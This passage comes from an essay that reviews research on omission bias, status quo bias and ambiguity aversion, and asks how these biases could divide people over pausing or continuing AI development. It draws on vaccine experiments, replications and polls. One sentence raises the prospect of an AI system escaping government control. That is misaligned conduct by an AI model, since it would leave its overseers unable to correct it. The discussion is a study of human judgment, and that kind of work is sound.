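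Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by showing half the participants the third row of the table, with a known 12% chance of catastrophe from pausing, and the other half the fourth row, with a known 16% chance from building. If ambiguity aversion shapes opinions about AI, the first group should lean towards pausing and the second towards building, even though the average odds favour the other option in each case. Researchers could also ask all participants to estimate each chance, which would show whether the unknown odds had changed their beliefs or only their choices.

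## Omission bias: harm from acting and harm from not acting

A parent who refuses a vaccine because its side effects might kill her child, leaving the child exposed to a deadlier disease, may be showing omission bias. The dispute over AI is similar, because building AI might cause a disaster, while not building it might allow one that AI would have prevented. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied the bias using imaginary vaccines, and also tested how people react to missing information that no one can obtain.

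### How much vaccine risk people accept

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 undergraduates to imagine a disease that kills 10 out of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent it completely, but side effects would kill some children, not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students named the highest death rate from side effects at which the government should still make the vaccine compulsory. Someone who only counts deaths would accept 9 in 10,000, because the vaccine would still save one child in every 10,000. Only 9% of the students gave a figure that high. Another 57% gave a figure between 1 and 8, and 23% would not accept any deaths from the vaccine.

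Many of the students objected to killing a child who would otherwise have lived, rather than to the expense or the compulsion. Raising the price from $2 to $10 a child made almost no difference. In another version, the vaccine was still compulsory, but the side effects would kill only children who would have died from the disease anyway, and 47% of the students then accepted 9 deaths in 10,000.

Ritov and Baron then asked 28 other students, 24 of whom understood the task, about a flu that kills 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children. Each student gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would vaccinate their own child and the highest at which they would support a law requiring vaccination. The table shows the average answers for five of the eight versions.

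| What the students read | Deaths accepted per 10,000, own child | Deaths accepted per 10,000, law |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 5.46 | 5.75 |
| Only 1% of children are susceptible to dying from the flu | 5.46 | 6.25 |
| Only 1% of children are susceptible to dying from the vaccine | 4.35 | 4.63 |
| The same, with a chemical in the body as the cause | 3.21 | 3.13 |
| The vaccine kills no one but sometimes fails to prevent the flu | 7.13 | 6.83 |

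Students gave much the same answers about the law as about their own child. This matters for AI because most of that debate is about policy for everyone.

### A risk group nobody can identify

In the table's third row, 100 of every 10,000 children are susceptible to dying from the vaccine and the rest are safe, but parents cannot test for susceptibility. This shouldn't change anyone's answer. Suppose a parent accepts 4 vaccine deaths in 10,000. If all 4 are among the 100 susceptible children, a susceptible child has a 4% chance of dying, and the parent's child has a 1% chance of being susceptible. The child's overall chance of dying is 1% × 4%, or 4 in 10,000, the same as without a risk group.

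Even so, 12 students became less willing to vaccinate and only 2 became more willing. When the risk group was for the flu, 4 became more willing and 4 less. The table's fourth row adds only that a certain chemical makes children susceptible, which doesn't help a parent who can't measure it. Ten students lowered their answers further, and none raised them.

Some students may have suspected that a determined parent could get the test done, so Ritov and Baron told 22 others that the test works only at birth and did not exist when their child was born. Eight were less willing to vaccinate than in the basic case, and one was more willing. The form of the question might also have drawn attention to the vaccine, so in a further experiment 30 students answered some questions by naming a number of vaccine deaths and others by naming a number of flu deaths. Overall, the vaccine risk group made 18 students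 less likely to vaccinate and 3 more likely. The flu risk group made 8 less likely and 10 more likely.

The students' reluctance to vaccinate does not seem to come from assuming the worst and picturing their own child in the risk group, as a maxmin chooser or someone with a hostility bias would. A parent who assumed the worst about the flu would be keener to vaccinate, and these students were not. In the last experiment, with 40 students, the vaccine killed 100 of every 100,000 children, and the deaths fell among either 1,000 or 10,000 susceptible children. A parent who pictures her child as susceptible would see a 10% chance of the vaccine killing the child in the first case and 1% in the second, yet the students were about equally reluctant in both.

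Ritov and Baron also describe an "immense omission bias" in this last experiment. When the vaccine caused 10 deaths per 100,000 and there was no risk group, the students on average would vaccinate only if the flu killed more than 2,584 per 100,000. This average is a poor guide to the typical student, because if just one in forty answered 100,000, meaning they would never vaccinate, that would add 2,500 to it. The risk-group comparison is more reliable because Ritov and Baron used logarithms, which reduces the effect of extreme answers.

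### Which course counts as the act

The risk-group experiments are a close laboratory parallel to the AI dispute. No parent could find out the facts that determined whether the child was better off with the vaccine, and the students treated this ignorance as a reason against vaccinating but not as a reason against leaving the child unvaccinated. If people reason about AI in the same way, their conclusions will depend on which course they see as the act. Someone who pictures a company switching on a machine that nobody understands sees building as the act, and will treat the ignorance as a reason not to build. Someone who pictures a government shutting down an industry sees regulating or pausing as the act, and will ask how anyone can justify it when nobody knows what the technology will do.

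The table gives a rough idea of how strong this effect could be. Students who accepted 5.46 vaccine deaths to prevent 10 flu deaths in effect counted each vaccine death as 1.8 flu deaths (10 ÷ 5.46). After reading about the vaccine risk group, they counted it as 2.3 (10 ÷ 4.35).

Suppose two people agree that building AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and pausing has a 20% chance. Both count harm from acting 1.8 times as heavily as harm from not acting. The first person sees building as the act, so she scores building at 18 and pausing at 20, and narrowly prefers to build. The second sees pausing as the act, so he scores pausing at 36 and building at 10, and also prefers to build. Then a speaker reminds them how little anyone knows about these systems, and both now count harm from acting 2.3 times as heavily. Her score for building rises to 23, so she wants a pause. His score for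 pausing rises to 46, so he becomes surer that development should go ahead.

These two people have the same beliefs about the dangers. They also don't need to disagree about which course has the clearer odds, as they would if ambiguity aversion were the cause of their disagreement. The weights are only illustrative, since they come from 24 students thinking about flu.

Whether people see building AI or banning it as the act probably depends on their role. An engineer about to start a training run would see building as the act, while a legislator considering a ban would see it as the ban. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, found that people preferred inaction even when inaction would lead to change. So a legislator could expect AI to transform the country and still see letting it happen as doing nothing.

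### Connolly and Reb's objection

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argue that the vaccine studies had neither shown a general reluctance to vaccinate nor explained why such a reluctance would be a bias. They gave 103 students and 192 other adults a choice in which the disease and the vaccine were about equally risky. Someone with an omission bias should refuse the vaccine, but a clear majority of both groups chose it. They also found problems with the earlier measures that could have made most people look opposed to vaccination when they were not. Stating the highest death rate one would accept is a strange and difficult task, and a simple choice is closer to what parents do.

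This is good evidence against the idea that most people are biased against vaccinating. It weakens the risk-group result less, because Ritov and Baron compared the same students' answers on the same scale with and without the extra information. A scale that makes everyone look reluctant would do so both times. Students who read a new fact might assume that the experimenter expects it to matter, but this would apply equally to the information about the flu risk group, which made no difference.

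Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new data that again showed the bias. They also tested a rival explanation from Prentice and Koehler, in *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making*, that people react more strongly to bad outcomes when the circumstances are abnormal. They found this effect, but it was too small to account for omission bias. They accepted that people differ a lot and that some prefer harm from acting, which is called action bias. But they argued that omission bias is a concern even if only a substantial minority have it. This seems right for vaccination, where a minority of refusals can let a disease spread. A substantial minority with the bias is also enough to help explain a split like the one over AI.

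Some evidence also comes from parents' actual decisions. Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, surveyed subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Of the 103 who replied, 43 had not vaccinated their children or did not intend to. These parents were more likely to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating. They were also more likely to show omission bias on test questions, even after the researchers allowed for their beliefs about the danger (*p* = 0.004).

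The survey sampled magazine readers, about half of whom replied, so it can't show how common the bias is. It also can't rule out that some parents refused the vaccine first and adopted the reasoning afterwards. But the method would suit AI well. Researchers could ask people how dangerous they think building AI and pausing would be, then test whether omission bias on unrelated questions helps predict which policy they support after accounting for those beliefs.

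### Replications and the pooled estimate

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) ran a preregistered replication of a classic study of moral judgments about other people, using 313 American participants (*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*). The original study appeared in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991). In one story, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing while his opponent orders it. Participants rated the player as more immoral when he recommended it (*d* = 0.45). The effect was about the same size in a second story, in which a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or says nothing (*d* = 0.47). Each participant saw only one version of each story, so the effect does not depend on participants comparing the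 two.

Jamison and colleagues solidly replicated the effect on blame, but they did not test vaccine choices or risk groups, and the prediction about AI depends on the risk-group effect. Ritov and Baron found that effect in four groups with 116 students in all, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than a replication by an independent team would be.

Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman pooled 49 effects from 21 samples in a preregistered meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022). The overall effect was *g* = 0.45, with a confidence interval from 0.14 (trivial) to 0.77 (nearly large). Tests for publication bias gave mixed results, but the effect survived most of the corrections. The estimate also seems sensitive to the details of the analysis, because their earlier poster on the same project, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, gives it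 as 0.80. The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgments of morality and blame, which makes the finding less applicable to the decision to build AI or pause.

In a preregistered experiment, Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani found no effect of omission bias (*No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, 2020). They asked 202 women to imagine that their one-year-old had symptoms such as vomiting and earache. Some read that the symptoms were side effects of a vaccine, and others that they came from a disease the child had not been vaccinated against. The two groups rated the symptoms as equally severe and later remembered them equally well.

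With about 100 women in each group, this experiment had roughly a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.45, but only about a 30% chance of detecting one of 0.2. The null result is therefore some evidence that the cause of vomiting doesn't change how unpleasant people think it is, but people could believe that and still think it worse to have caused the vomiting. Jiménez and colleagues also note that the women might have answered differently if they had chosen whether to vaccinate, instead of being told whether they had.

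### Blame, causation and regret

Ritov and Baron explain the risk-group effect mainly by feelings of responsibility. One student in a pilot study wrote, "It would have been my fault if the child died from the vaccine." People who feel this way, but would not feel responsible for a death from flu, have no reason to dwell on what they don't know about the flu. People also want to look for missing information before they act, and Ritov and Baron think this wish persists even when the information is impossible to get. Waiting until more is known can therefore seem sensible even if no one will learn anything by waiting.

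Beliefs about causation also matter, since Spranca and colleagues found that people who judged harmful omissions less harshly tended to think that omissions do not cause outcomes. This fits the last row of the vaccine table, where students accepted more deaths from a vaccine that failed than from one that killed. Baron and Ritov later concluded that the bias depends largely on whether someone causes harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether they act.

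If they are right, the prediction about AI is weaker. If an AI system kills people, the deaths are a fairly direct result of building it. The worst harms of a pause would mostly come indirectly, through a disease going uncured or a rival government building the system instead. Even someone who sees the pause as the act might therefore give these harms little extra weight. Omission bias would then push almost everyone towards caution and could not explain why some people favour going ahead. A pause would do some direct harm, such as closing companies and putting people out of work, but few people would weigh that against extinction.

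Anticipated regret could explain both conclusions more easily. Connolly and Reb found that people's vaccination choices followed the regret they expected to feel if things went badly, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Similarly, one person might expect to regret allowing an AI that killed everyone, while another might expect to regret delaying a cure that would have saved her father.

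But the evidence on regret is inconsistent. In earlier research, people expected more regret after a harmful action than after a harmful omission. Participants in Jamison and colleagues' study instead thought that the characters who had stayed silent would feel slightly more regret. These characters meant to do harm, so participants may have thought they would regret not having done more to get what they wanted. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) argue in *The omission strategy* that researchers should separate people's judgments of others from their own choices, where expected regret is a plausible explanation. This distinction separates a minister's decision on a pause from voters' later judgment of her.

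### When the distinction makes sense

Treating acts and omissions differently is often reasonable. Ritov and Baron point out that people who cause harm by acting usually know more about what they are doing, and more often intend the harm, than people who let harm happen. They think the distinction stops being relevant when someone knows the consequences of both options and has to choose. Suppose you can kill 5 people or let 10 die, and chance picks the victims from the same population in either case. Everyone in that population has half the risk of dying if you act, so everyone should want you to act. Some philosophers defend the distinction with intuitions about particular cases, but Ritov and Baron reply that the reliability of those intuitions is what is in dispute.

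Their argument holds only if the same people face both risks. A company that builds a dangerous AI system imposes a risk on millions of people who never agreed to it and may not share in the profits. It is reasonable to demand more of someone who imposes a risk on others than of someone who fails to provide a benefit. A supporter of going ahead can make a similar argument about the state, which would have to coerce people to enforce a pause. Each side can therefore have an unbiased reason to think the other's course is the one that needs justifying. *Nudging Immunity*, an article that argues for vaccinating children in schools by default, similarly concedes that preferences of this kind are "not necessarily irrational" and might survive careful reflection.

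The ignorance in the vaccine experiments is also simpler than ignorance about AI. The students knew that the overall chance of death stayed the same, so learning about a risk group gave them no reason to change their minds. No one knows the overall chance of an AI catastrophe, and learning that a system has hidden weaknesses should probably raise a person's estimate. Parents in the experiment could never get the test, but AI researchers may be able to develop better ones. If a two-year pause would yield a reliable way to detect dangerous systems, treating ignorance as a reason not to build them yet is ordinary prudence. Waiting loses much of this advantage if researchers can learn what they need only by building the systems.

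### Omission bias on the three tests

Omission bias passes the first test for judgments of blame. The evidence is weaker for decisions, and the risk-group effect needs more support from other laboratories.

On the second test, the bias could lead to both conclusions if people disagree about which course is the act. Writers who apply it to new technology don't always allow for this. For example, *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, an article about improving mental performance with drugs and other means, argues that omission bias leads people to overrate the harm of introducing them. This assumes that introducing the technology is the act. Someone who sees a ban as the act could overrate the ban's harm through the same bias. But if direct causation matters most, as Baron and Ritov think, the bias would favour caution much more often than going ahead.

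No published experiment seems to have run the third test, which would vary which AI policy people see as the act. Two studies come close. *Particip-AI* (2024) asked members of the public to consider the harms of developing various AI applications and of not developing them, but did not vary which of these was the act. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a survey experiment in seven countries on whether regulation should put innovation or safety first, which is a different question.

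*OMIT the Action* (2026) describes a test for AI models that uses pairs of mirrored scenarios, such as whether to euthanise an injured deer and whether to stop a friend who is about to do it. A model that recommends doing nothing in both cases shows omission bias, because the deer lives in one case and dies in the other. The same design would work for testing people's views on AI policy. Half the participants would read that a laboratory will train a powerful system unless the government stops it, and the other half that the laboratory will train it only if the government gives permission. If participants have omission bias, more of them would let the training happen in the first version than in the second. If they also treat uncertainty as a reason not to act, telling them that nobody can predict what the system will do should widen this gap.

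Opinion polls give only indirect evidence. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (PPC, 2025) found that Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but that majorities of both parties still favoured five proposals to regulate AI. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that "no regulation" lost to every alternative. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% faulted the government for an omission, saying it had done "too little" to regulate AI. These results are hard to reconcile with a widespread bias against regulating. They could mean that most Americans see building AI, rather than regulating it, as the act, or simply that they think unregulated AI is more dangerous than regulation.

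## Status quo bias: keeping to the present course

A legislator who lets AI development continue may be avoiding taking action, or she may prefer to keep what is already in place, which is status quo bias. This bias could divide people over AI if they disagree about what the status quo is. They easily might, because a pause would keep some things as they are and change others.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, ran the first controlled experiments on the bias. One of their examples is a small West German town that the government had to move because it sat on a coal deposit. Planners offered the residents scores of layouts for the new site, and the residents chose one much like the old town's, whose winding streets had grown up over centuries without a plan. Their choice may have reflected bias or simply a liking for their town. An experiment can separate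 these explanations by giving different people the same options and changing only which one is already in place.

### The great-uncle's investments

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree, a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. Some students read a neutral version of each question, in which every option was new. Others read a version in which one option was the existing arrangement. Each student saw only one version of each question.

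In one question, the student has inherited money and chooses among four investments. Shares in a moderate-risk company have a 50% chance of rising 30% in a year and a 30% chance of falling 20%. Shares in a high-risk company have a 40% chance of doubling and a 30% chance of falling 40%. Treasury bills return a nearly certain 9%, and municipal bonds pay 6% free of tax. In the neutral version, the inheritance is a sum of money. In each of the other versions, a significant part of it is already in one of the four investments, and the student reads that taxes and commissions on any change are insignificant. The table shows how many students chose each investment.

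| Investment | Already in the portfolio | Neutral version | Something else in the portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Every investment was most popular when the great-uncle already held it. But the groups were small, and only the gap for municipal bonds (47% against 21%) was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The effect is clearer when the versions are combined. Of the 111 students who inherited an existing investment, 37 kept it, compared with about 25 predicted from choices in the neutral version.

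Samuelson and Zeckhauser then pooled six questions of this kind. If a share *N* of students choose an option in the neutral version, they estimated that

share choosing it when it is the existing option = 0.17 + 0.83 × *N*,

and that the share falls to 0.83 × *N* when something else is the existing option. It is as if 17 students in every 100 took whatever was already there and the other 83 chose as they would have anyway. An option that half the students would choose in the neutral version therefore gets about 59% as the existing option and 41% as the alternative.

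The bias also appeared when students could choose any point on a scale. In another question, they divided water between a town and its farmers during a drought, after reading how much the previous water commissioner had given the town. Students gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when he had given it 300,000. A difference of 200,000 acre-feet in the previous allocation therefore changed the students' average by 47,000, or about a quarter as much.

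In discussions afterwards, most students accepted that the pattern was real but doubted that they had shown it themselves. Those who had noticed the label said it shouldn't make much difference. That makes the pattern a better candidate for a bias than ambiguity aversion, which most people in Slovic and Tversky's study kept after hearing the argument against it.

### Health plans and pensions

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked for the bias in decisions with real consequences. Harvard University let its employees choose a health plan each year, and added several new plans in the 1980s. Only about 3% of employees switched in a typical year. They may have been happy with their plans, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared them with new employees of the same age, who had no existing plan. Among people aged 32 to 41, 12% of new employees chose the long-established Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan,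 compared with 33% of those who had enrolled before 1980. Among those aged 52 to 61, the figures were 25% and 50%. Existing employees would have had to switch about ten times as often for their choices to resemble those of new employees.

However, some of the long-standing members may have stayed because the rival plans would have meant giving up a doctor they trusted, a real loss that newcomers did not face. Their one large move fits this explanation. When Blue Cross/Blue Shield introduced a cheaper plan that still let members choose their own doctors, 466 of its existing members transferred to it within a year.

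The pension data are weaker. In 1986, about 850,000 people, many of them university teachers, were dividing their contributions between a fund of shares and a fund of bonds and similar assets. They could change the division every year at no cost, but only 28% had ever done so, and only a third felt that their original choice had been informed. Yet new and existing members of the same age mostly chose similar divisions. Among those in their thirties, for example, 49% of new members and 48% of existing members split the money evenly. The data clearly show inertia, but they provide little evidence that it kept people from divisions they would otherwise have chosen.

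### Good and bad reasons to stay put

Some reasons for keeping an existing arrangement are sensible. Changing can take a lot of money or work, which is why countries don't all adopt one language. Working out whether to change also takes effort, so someone who chose carefully once may reasonably decide not to reconsider every year. And a person who knows nothing about a budget might assume that whoever set it had a reason.

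Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, is harder to defend. Students playing the head of a consulting firm valued the same building, the better of two offices, at about 10% of its rent when the firm would be moving into it and about 22% when the firm would be moving out. But loss aversion can't easily explain all of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's results, because the bias also appeared in questions that described no gains or losses, such as how to divide a road-safety budget.

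Fear of regret is another possible cause, since people often expect to feel worse about a bad result if they departed from normal practice. Samuelson and Zeckhauser observe that most parents would never leave a sleeping baby alone at home during a 15-minute errand, but many would take the baby along in the car, where the danger is arguably about ten times as great. Avoiding regret is a poor reason for choosing a policy that affects millions of people who won't share the policymaker's feelings, though it might be a fair reason for a choice that affects only the chooser.

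People also keep going because of what they have already spent, or because changing course would mean admitting a mistake. A rational decision would ignore money that no one can recover. An investigation into the collapse of the Teton Dam found that the American agency responsible had never stopped building a dam after starting work on it, even when it found safety flaws. In AI, this kind of commitment would incline people who have invested money or a career in the field to favour going ahead, and would have little effect on anyone else.

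### Keeping things as they are and doing nothing

In most of these examples, people keep the existing arrangement by doing nothing. The great-uncle's shares stay where they are unless the student sells them, so a student who kept them may have been showing omission bias rather than status quo bias. Ritov and Baron separated the two biases in 1992 by using cases in which things will change unless someone acts.

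Ritov and Baron had 20 students read five stories and rank how the characters would feel. In one story, an investment manager asks two men whether they object to his switching their shares to another company. Frank does not object, and his shares are switched. Henry objects and keeps what he has. Each then learns that he would have been $1,200 better off had he done the opposite. If people mainly regret change, Frank should feel worse. But 14 of the students thought, in most of the stories, that the person who had acted to keep things as they were, like Henry, would feel worse. Only 4 thought the opposite.

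In a second experiment, fifty students chose between pairs of options, such as two student loan schemes, one with higher payments and the other with more years to pay. In some versions their present scheme would continue unless they asked for a change, and in others a new scheme would replace it unless they objected. When Ritov and Baron changed only which option required action, some students' choices reversed, and 72% of those reversals favoured inaction. When they changed only which scheme was the present one, 51% of reversals favoured the present scheme, which is no better than chance.

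The present option did have an advantage (62%) when students had to act whichever option they chose. People may therefore prefer the existing state most strongly when doing nothing isn't an option, as when a parliament has to vote on whether to renew a law. But much of what psychologists had called status quo bias was probably omission bias.

If governments leave AI companies alone, the companies will presumably keep building more capable systems. A voter who dislikes change would want the government to step in, while one who dislikes taking action would want it to stay out. Judging by the students Ritov and Baron studied, the dislike of taking action is stronger.

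### The question about the car

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the 1988 questions in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans recruited online. A close repetition was overdue because the original groups were small. Xiao and colleagues calculated that, on average, the 1988 study had only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported.

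The bias appeared again in three of the four questions. It was strongest and most consistent for the road-safety budget, where the weakest effect in the first experiment was 0.44 on Cohen's *h*, roughly the gap between 20% and 40%. Effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 for a choice between jobs at different colleges, and from 0.16 to 0.47 for the great-uncle's investments. Each of the four investments was again most popular when the great-uncle already held it, but two of the differences were small enough to be chance.

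The fourth question was about the colour of a new car. The buyer has ordered a station wagon, and two days ago the dealer rang to say that one was available in a particular colour. In 1988, every colour was much more popular when the dealer had it than when he had a different one. In the first of the new experiments, no colour was significantly more popular when the dealer had it. In the second, red was clearly more popular and tan marginally so, but silver was less popular.

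Xiao and colleagues suggest several reasons. Most people know which colours they like, and the buyer did not choose the available colour. The arrangement was also only two days old. Switching colours costs nothing and has a predictable result, whereas moving to another college might mean leaving friends for a job that turns out badly.

If that last reason is right, it weakens the case for calling the other results a bias. People may stay with an existing job or budget because they suspect that changing it has drawbacks no one has mentioned, and in real life they would often be right. Xiao and colleagues could not test this. On this explanation, status quo effects are likely in decisions about AI, because any change of course would be expensive and hard to predict, but it will be difficult to show that these effects are irrational.

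### What happens if nobody chooses

Default effects are a related area of research. A default is the option people get if they make no choice, such as a pension scheme that enrols them automatically.

Mei Yam and Gilad Feldman planned a registered report to separate default effects from status quo bias. They started from *Partitioning default effects* (2011), a study by Dinner and others of how people choose between types of light bulb, which Yam and Feldman thought had measured status quo bias instead. Their *Reply to PCIRR decision letter #393* describes a plan to vary both which bulb was the existing one and which was the default, including versions with neither. Chambers (2023) reports in *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect* that the plan was approved in June 2023. No results seem to have appeared since.

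Several meta-analyses found that defaults have medium to strong effects, which would make them among the most powerful "nudges" (small changes in how someone presents a choice). Later analyses of nudges in general found much weaker effects after correcting for publication bias. Laurens van Gestel, who reviewed Yam and Feldman's plan, objected to applying that finding to defaults. The only peer-reviewed check he knew of on default studies, from a 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and others, suggested that researchers had, if anything, under-reported large effects. He also said he would not be surprised if publication bias affected default studies too. So the correction for nudges doesn't show that default effects are small, but the uncorrected estimates may still be too high.

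Individual studies also give reasons for caution about default effects. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) tried to replicate a well-known 2002 experiment on consent to receive health information and found no default effect, either in the replication or in a version about organ donation. Kalkstein reports a field experiment with a sample of 32,508 in which a default led more high school students to register for a test but did not significantly change how many took it. Similarly, a law requiring AI companies to apply for permission might change what people say they support without changing how they act when a particular system comes up for approval.

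### A level or a rate

The "present course" of AI could plausibly mean steady technical progress, which a pause would end. It could also mean a world in which no machine is more capable than people at most kinds of work, and further development would end that.

Suppose AI capability is at level *C* today and rises at a rate of *r* per year. After *t* more years of development it will be *C* + *r* × *t*, and after a pause of the same length it will still be *C*. As long as *r* is above zero, no policy can keep both the level and the rate unchanged, because continuing development raises the level and pausing it cuts the rate to zero.

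Loss aversion then leads people with the same beliefs to opposite conclusions. Suppose two people agree that, compared with pausing, building more capable AI would bring medical advances worth 5 units and dangers amounting to 4 units of harm. Without bias, both would build. Now suppose both count losses double. The first thinks of today's level of AI as the present course, so she counts the advances as a gain of 5 and the dangers as a loss of 8, and she wants a pause. The second thinks of continued progress as the present course, so he counts a pause as a gain of 4 in safety and a loss of 10 in medical advances, and he wants to continue. The bias has changed only her conclusion. If the dangers were 5 and the advances 4, both would pause without bias, and the bias would change only his conclusion.

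*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey that offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with very reliable service, 60% preferred their existing arrangement and only 6% wanted the cheaper, less reliable one. Among customers who already had the less reliable service, 58% preferred to keep it and only 6% wanted the more reliable one. The two groups may have differed in other ways (some customers with poor service may have adapted to it, for example), but each group's preference matched what it was used to.

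The 1988 formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If people were evenly divided between building and pausing, describing progress as the present course would produce a majority of about 59 to 41 for building, while describing today's level as the present course would produce the same majority for a pause. That is enough to reverse an opinion poll or a close vote. But it would not change most people's opinions, so this bias could explain only a modest part of the disagreement, even if results from MBA students applied to AI.

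Cowen claims that there is no "ongoing stasis" to preserve, which implies that keeping the world at its present level is not an option. If he is right, people who compare AI with an unchanging world are comparing it with something nobody can have. But countries could go through wars, recessions and medical breakthroughs for another twenty years without anyone building a machine more capable than people. The cautious side needs enough governments to be able to prevent such a machine from being built. Cowen doubts that they can, but the fact that the world keeps changing in other ways doesn't settle whether he is right about that.

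His claim also makes it easy to treat AI's recent rate of improvement as the new present course. If change is coming whatever anyone does, going ahead can seem to need no defence. But a world in which AI kept improving at that rate would be at least as unfamiliar as one in which it stopped, and the claim that disruption is inevitable doesn't give a reason to choose one over the other.

### The reversal test

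Bostrom and Ord were writing about making people more intelligent, perhaps by genetic engineering. Like Cowen and Alexander on AI, they accept that no one can know the long-term consequences. They say the same is true of marrying or backing a major social reform. In such cases people have to rely partly on intuition, so removing a bias may improve their judgment more than collecting further facts would.

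Their reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias. People who think that raising human intelligence would make the world worse are asked whether lowering it would make the world better. Most would say no, which implies that they think intelligence is already at or near the best level. That is possible but unlikely, since intelligence could have had many different levels, so they owe an explanation of why the present one is so good. The Alignment Forum's page *Reversal test* applies the same reasoning to lifespan. Anyone who opposes longer lives should either welcome shorter ones or explain why the current length is about right.

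Under the test, someone who opposes slowing AI development should say whether speeding it up would be better, and vice versa. Supporters of faster development and supporters of a pause both pass easily. Moderates who think any change of pace would be a mistake have to explain why the current pace is best. That pace is the result of investment, competition and the supply of chips, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if these had produced the best possible speed.

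Applying the test to the level of capability changes who has to defend their position. Someone who wants to freeze AI where it is should say whether withdrawing the models released over the past year would be better still and, if not, why today's level is the right one. Supporters of development don't have to defend today's level, since they want it to rise. The choice of which quantity to reverse therefore determines who has to answer, and the test can't settle whether the present course is a level or a rate.

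Both positions can be defended with more than a preference for what exists. A supporter of a freeze can say that people have some experience of today's systems, that withdrawing them would be costly, and that the serious danger lies in more advanced systems, at a level no one knows. Someone walking towards a cliff in fog has reason to stop without having any reason to go back. A defender of the current pace might say that going slower would let a reckless rival take the lead, and that going faster would leave safety research behind. Each answer needs evidence, but Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet the challenge.

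It can also be reasonable to favour an existing state because laws and habits may have adapted to it and leaving it may be irreversible. Both reasons support keeping the current level of AI more than keeping the current rate of progress. People have lived without superhuman machines for all of history, whereas the recent pace of AI progress is only a few years old and few institutions have adapted to it. A government can also lift a pause, but it may not be able to regain control of a system that has escaped it. A pause would still do irreversible harm to anyone who died waiting for a cure. The cautious side may also be biased, since people tend to think well of things merely because they have lasted a long time.

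### Status quo bias on the three tests

Xiao and colleagues replicated the effect, but they repeated only four questions and changed only whether an option was labeled as the status quo, so their results are weak evidence about arrangements that people have chosen and lived with. They also didn't separate status quo bias from omission bias, and Ritov and Baron's results suggest that omission bias is a large part of the effect.

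Status quo bias can lead people to opposite conclusions about AI, because keeping to the present course can mean either keeping AI at its present level or letting it advance at its present rate. But which of these a person chooses may depend on what they already believe. Someone who thinks a pause is impossible is unlikely to see today's level as something to keep, and that belief could explain their conclusion without any bias.

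No published study seems to have tested status quo bias in judgments about AI. The experiment outlined for omission bias would test it too if it also varied the present course. The table shows what each bias predicts.

| What participants read | Status quo bias favours | Omission bias favours |
|---|---|---|
| No machine today outperforms people, and none will unless the government approves it | Pausing | Pausing |
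| No machine today outperforms people, but companies will build one unless the government stops them | Pausing | Building |
| AI has improved steadily for years and will continue to unless the government stops it | Building | Building |
| AI has improved steadily for years, but will stop unless the government renews its approval | Building | Pausing |

The second and fourth rows are the informative ones. If Ritov and Baron's findings carry over to AI, more people would choose to build in the second row than in the fourth, even though the second describes the present course as a world without superhuman machines.

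## Affect and availability: judging by feeling and by what comes to mind

Ambiguity aversion, omission bias and status quo bias mostly lead people who accept the same odds to make different choices, whereas affect and availability would change the odds people accept. Someone may think AI is dangerous because it gives her a bad feeling, or because disasters come to mind more easily than cures, and then choose sensibly given that belief.

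### One feeling behind two judgments

People who think a technology is risky usually also think it does little good. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, measured this pattern in two ways, found it robust, and linked it to people's overall opinion of the technology. Those who liked an activity tended to judge its risks as low and its benefits as high, and those who disliked it did the opposite.

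This is odd, because a large risk doesn't make a benefit small. The fun of roller-blading has little to do with the chance of being hit by a car. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) argues that risks and benefits in the real world tend, if anything, to rise together. A very useful technology may be safe or dangerous, but societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

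The affect heuristic is a proposed explanation for why people who think a technology is riskier also tend to think it is less beneficial. On this account, working out how risky nuclear power is takes a lot of effort, so people consult their overall good or bad feeling about it. They consult the same feeling when asked how beneficial it is, so people who feel good about nuclear power judge its risk to be low and its benefit high, and people who feel bad about it do the reverse.

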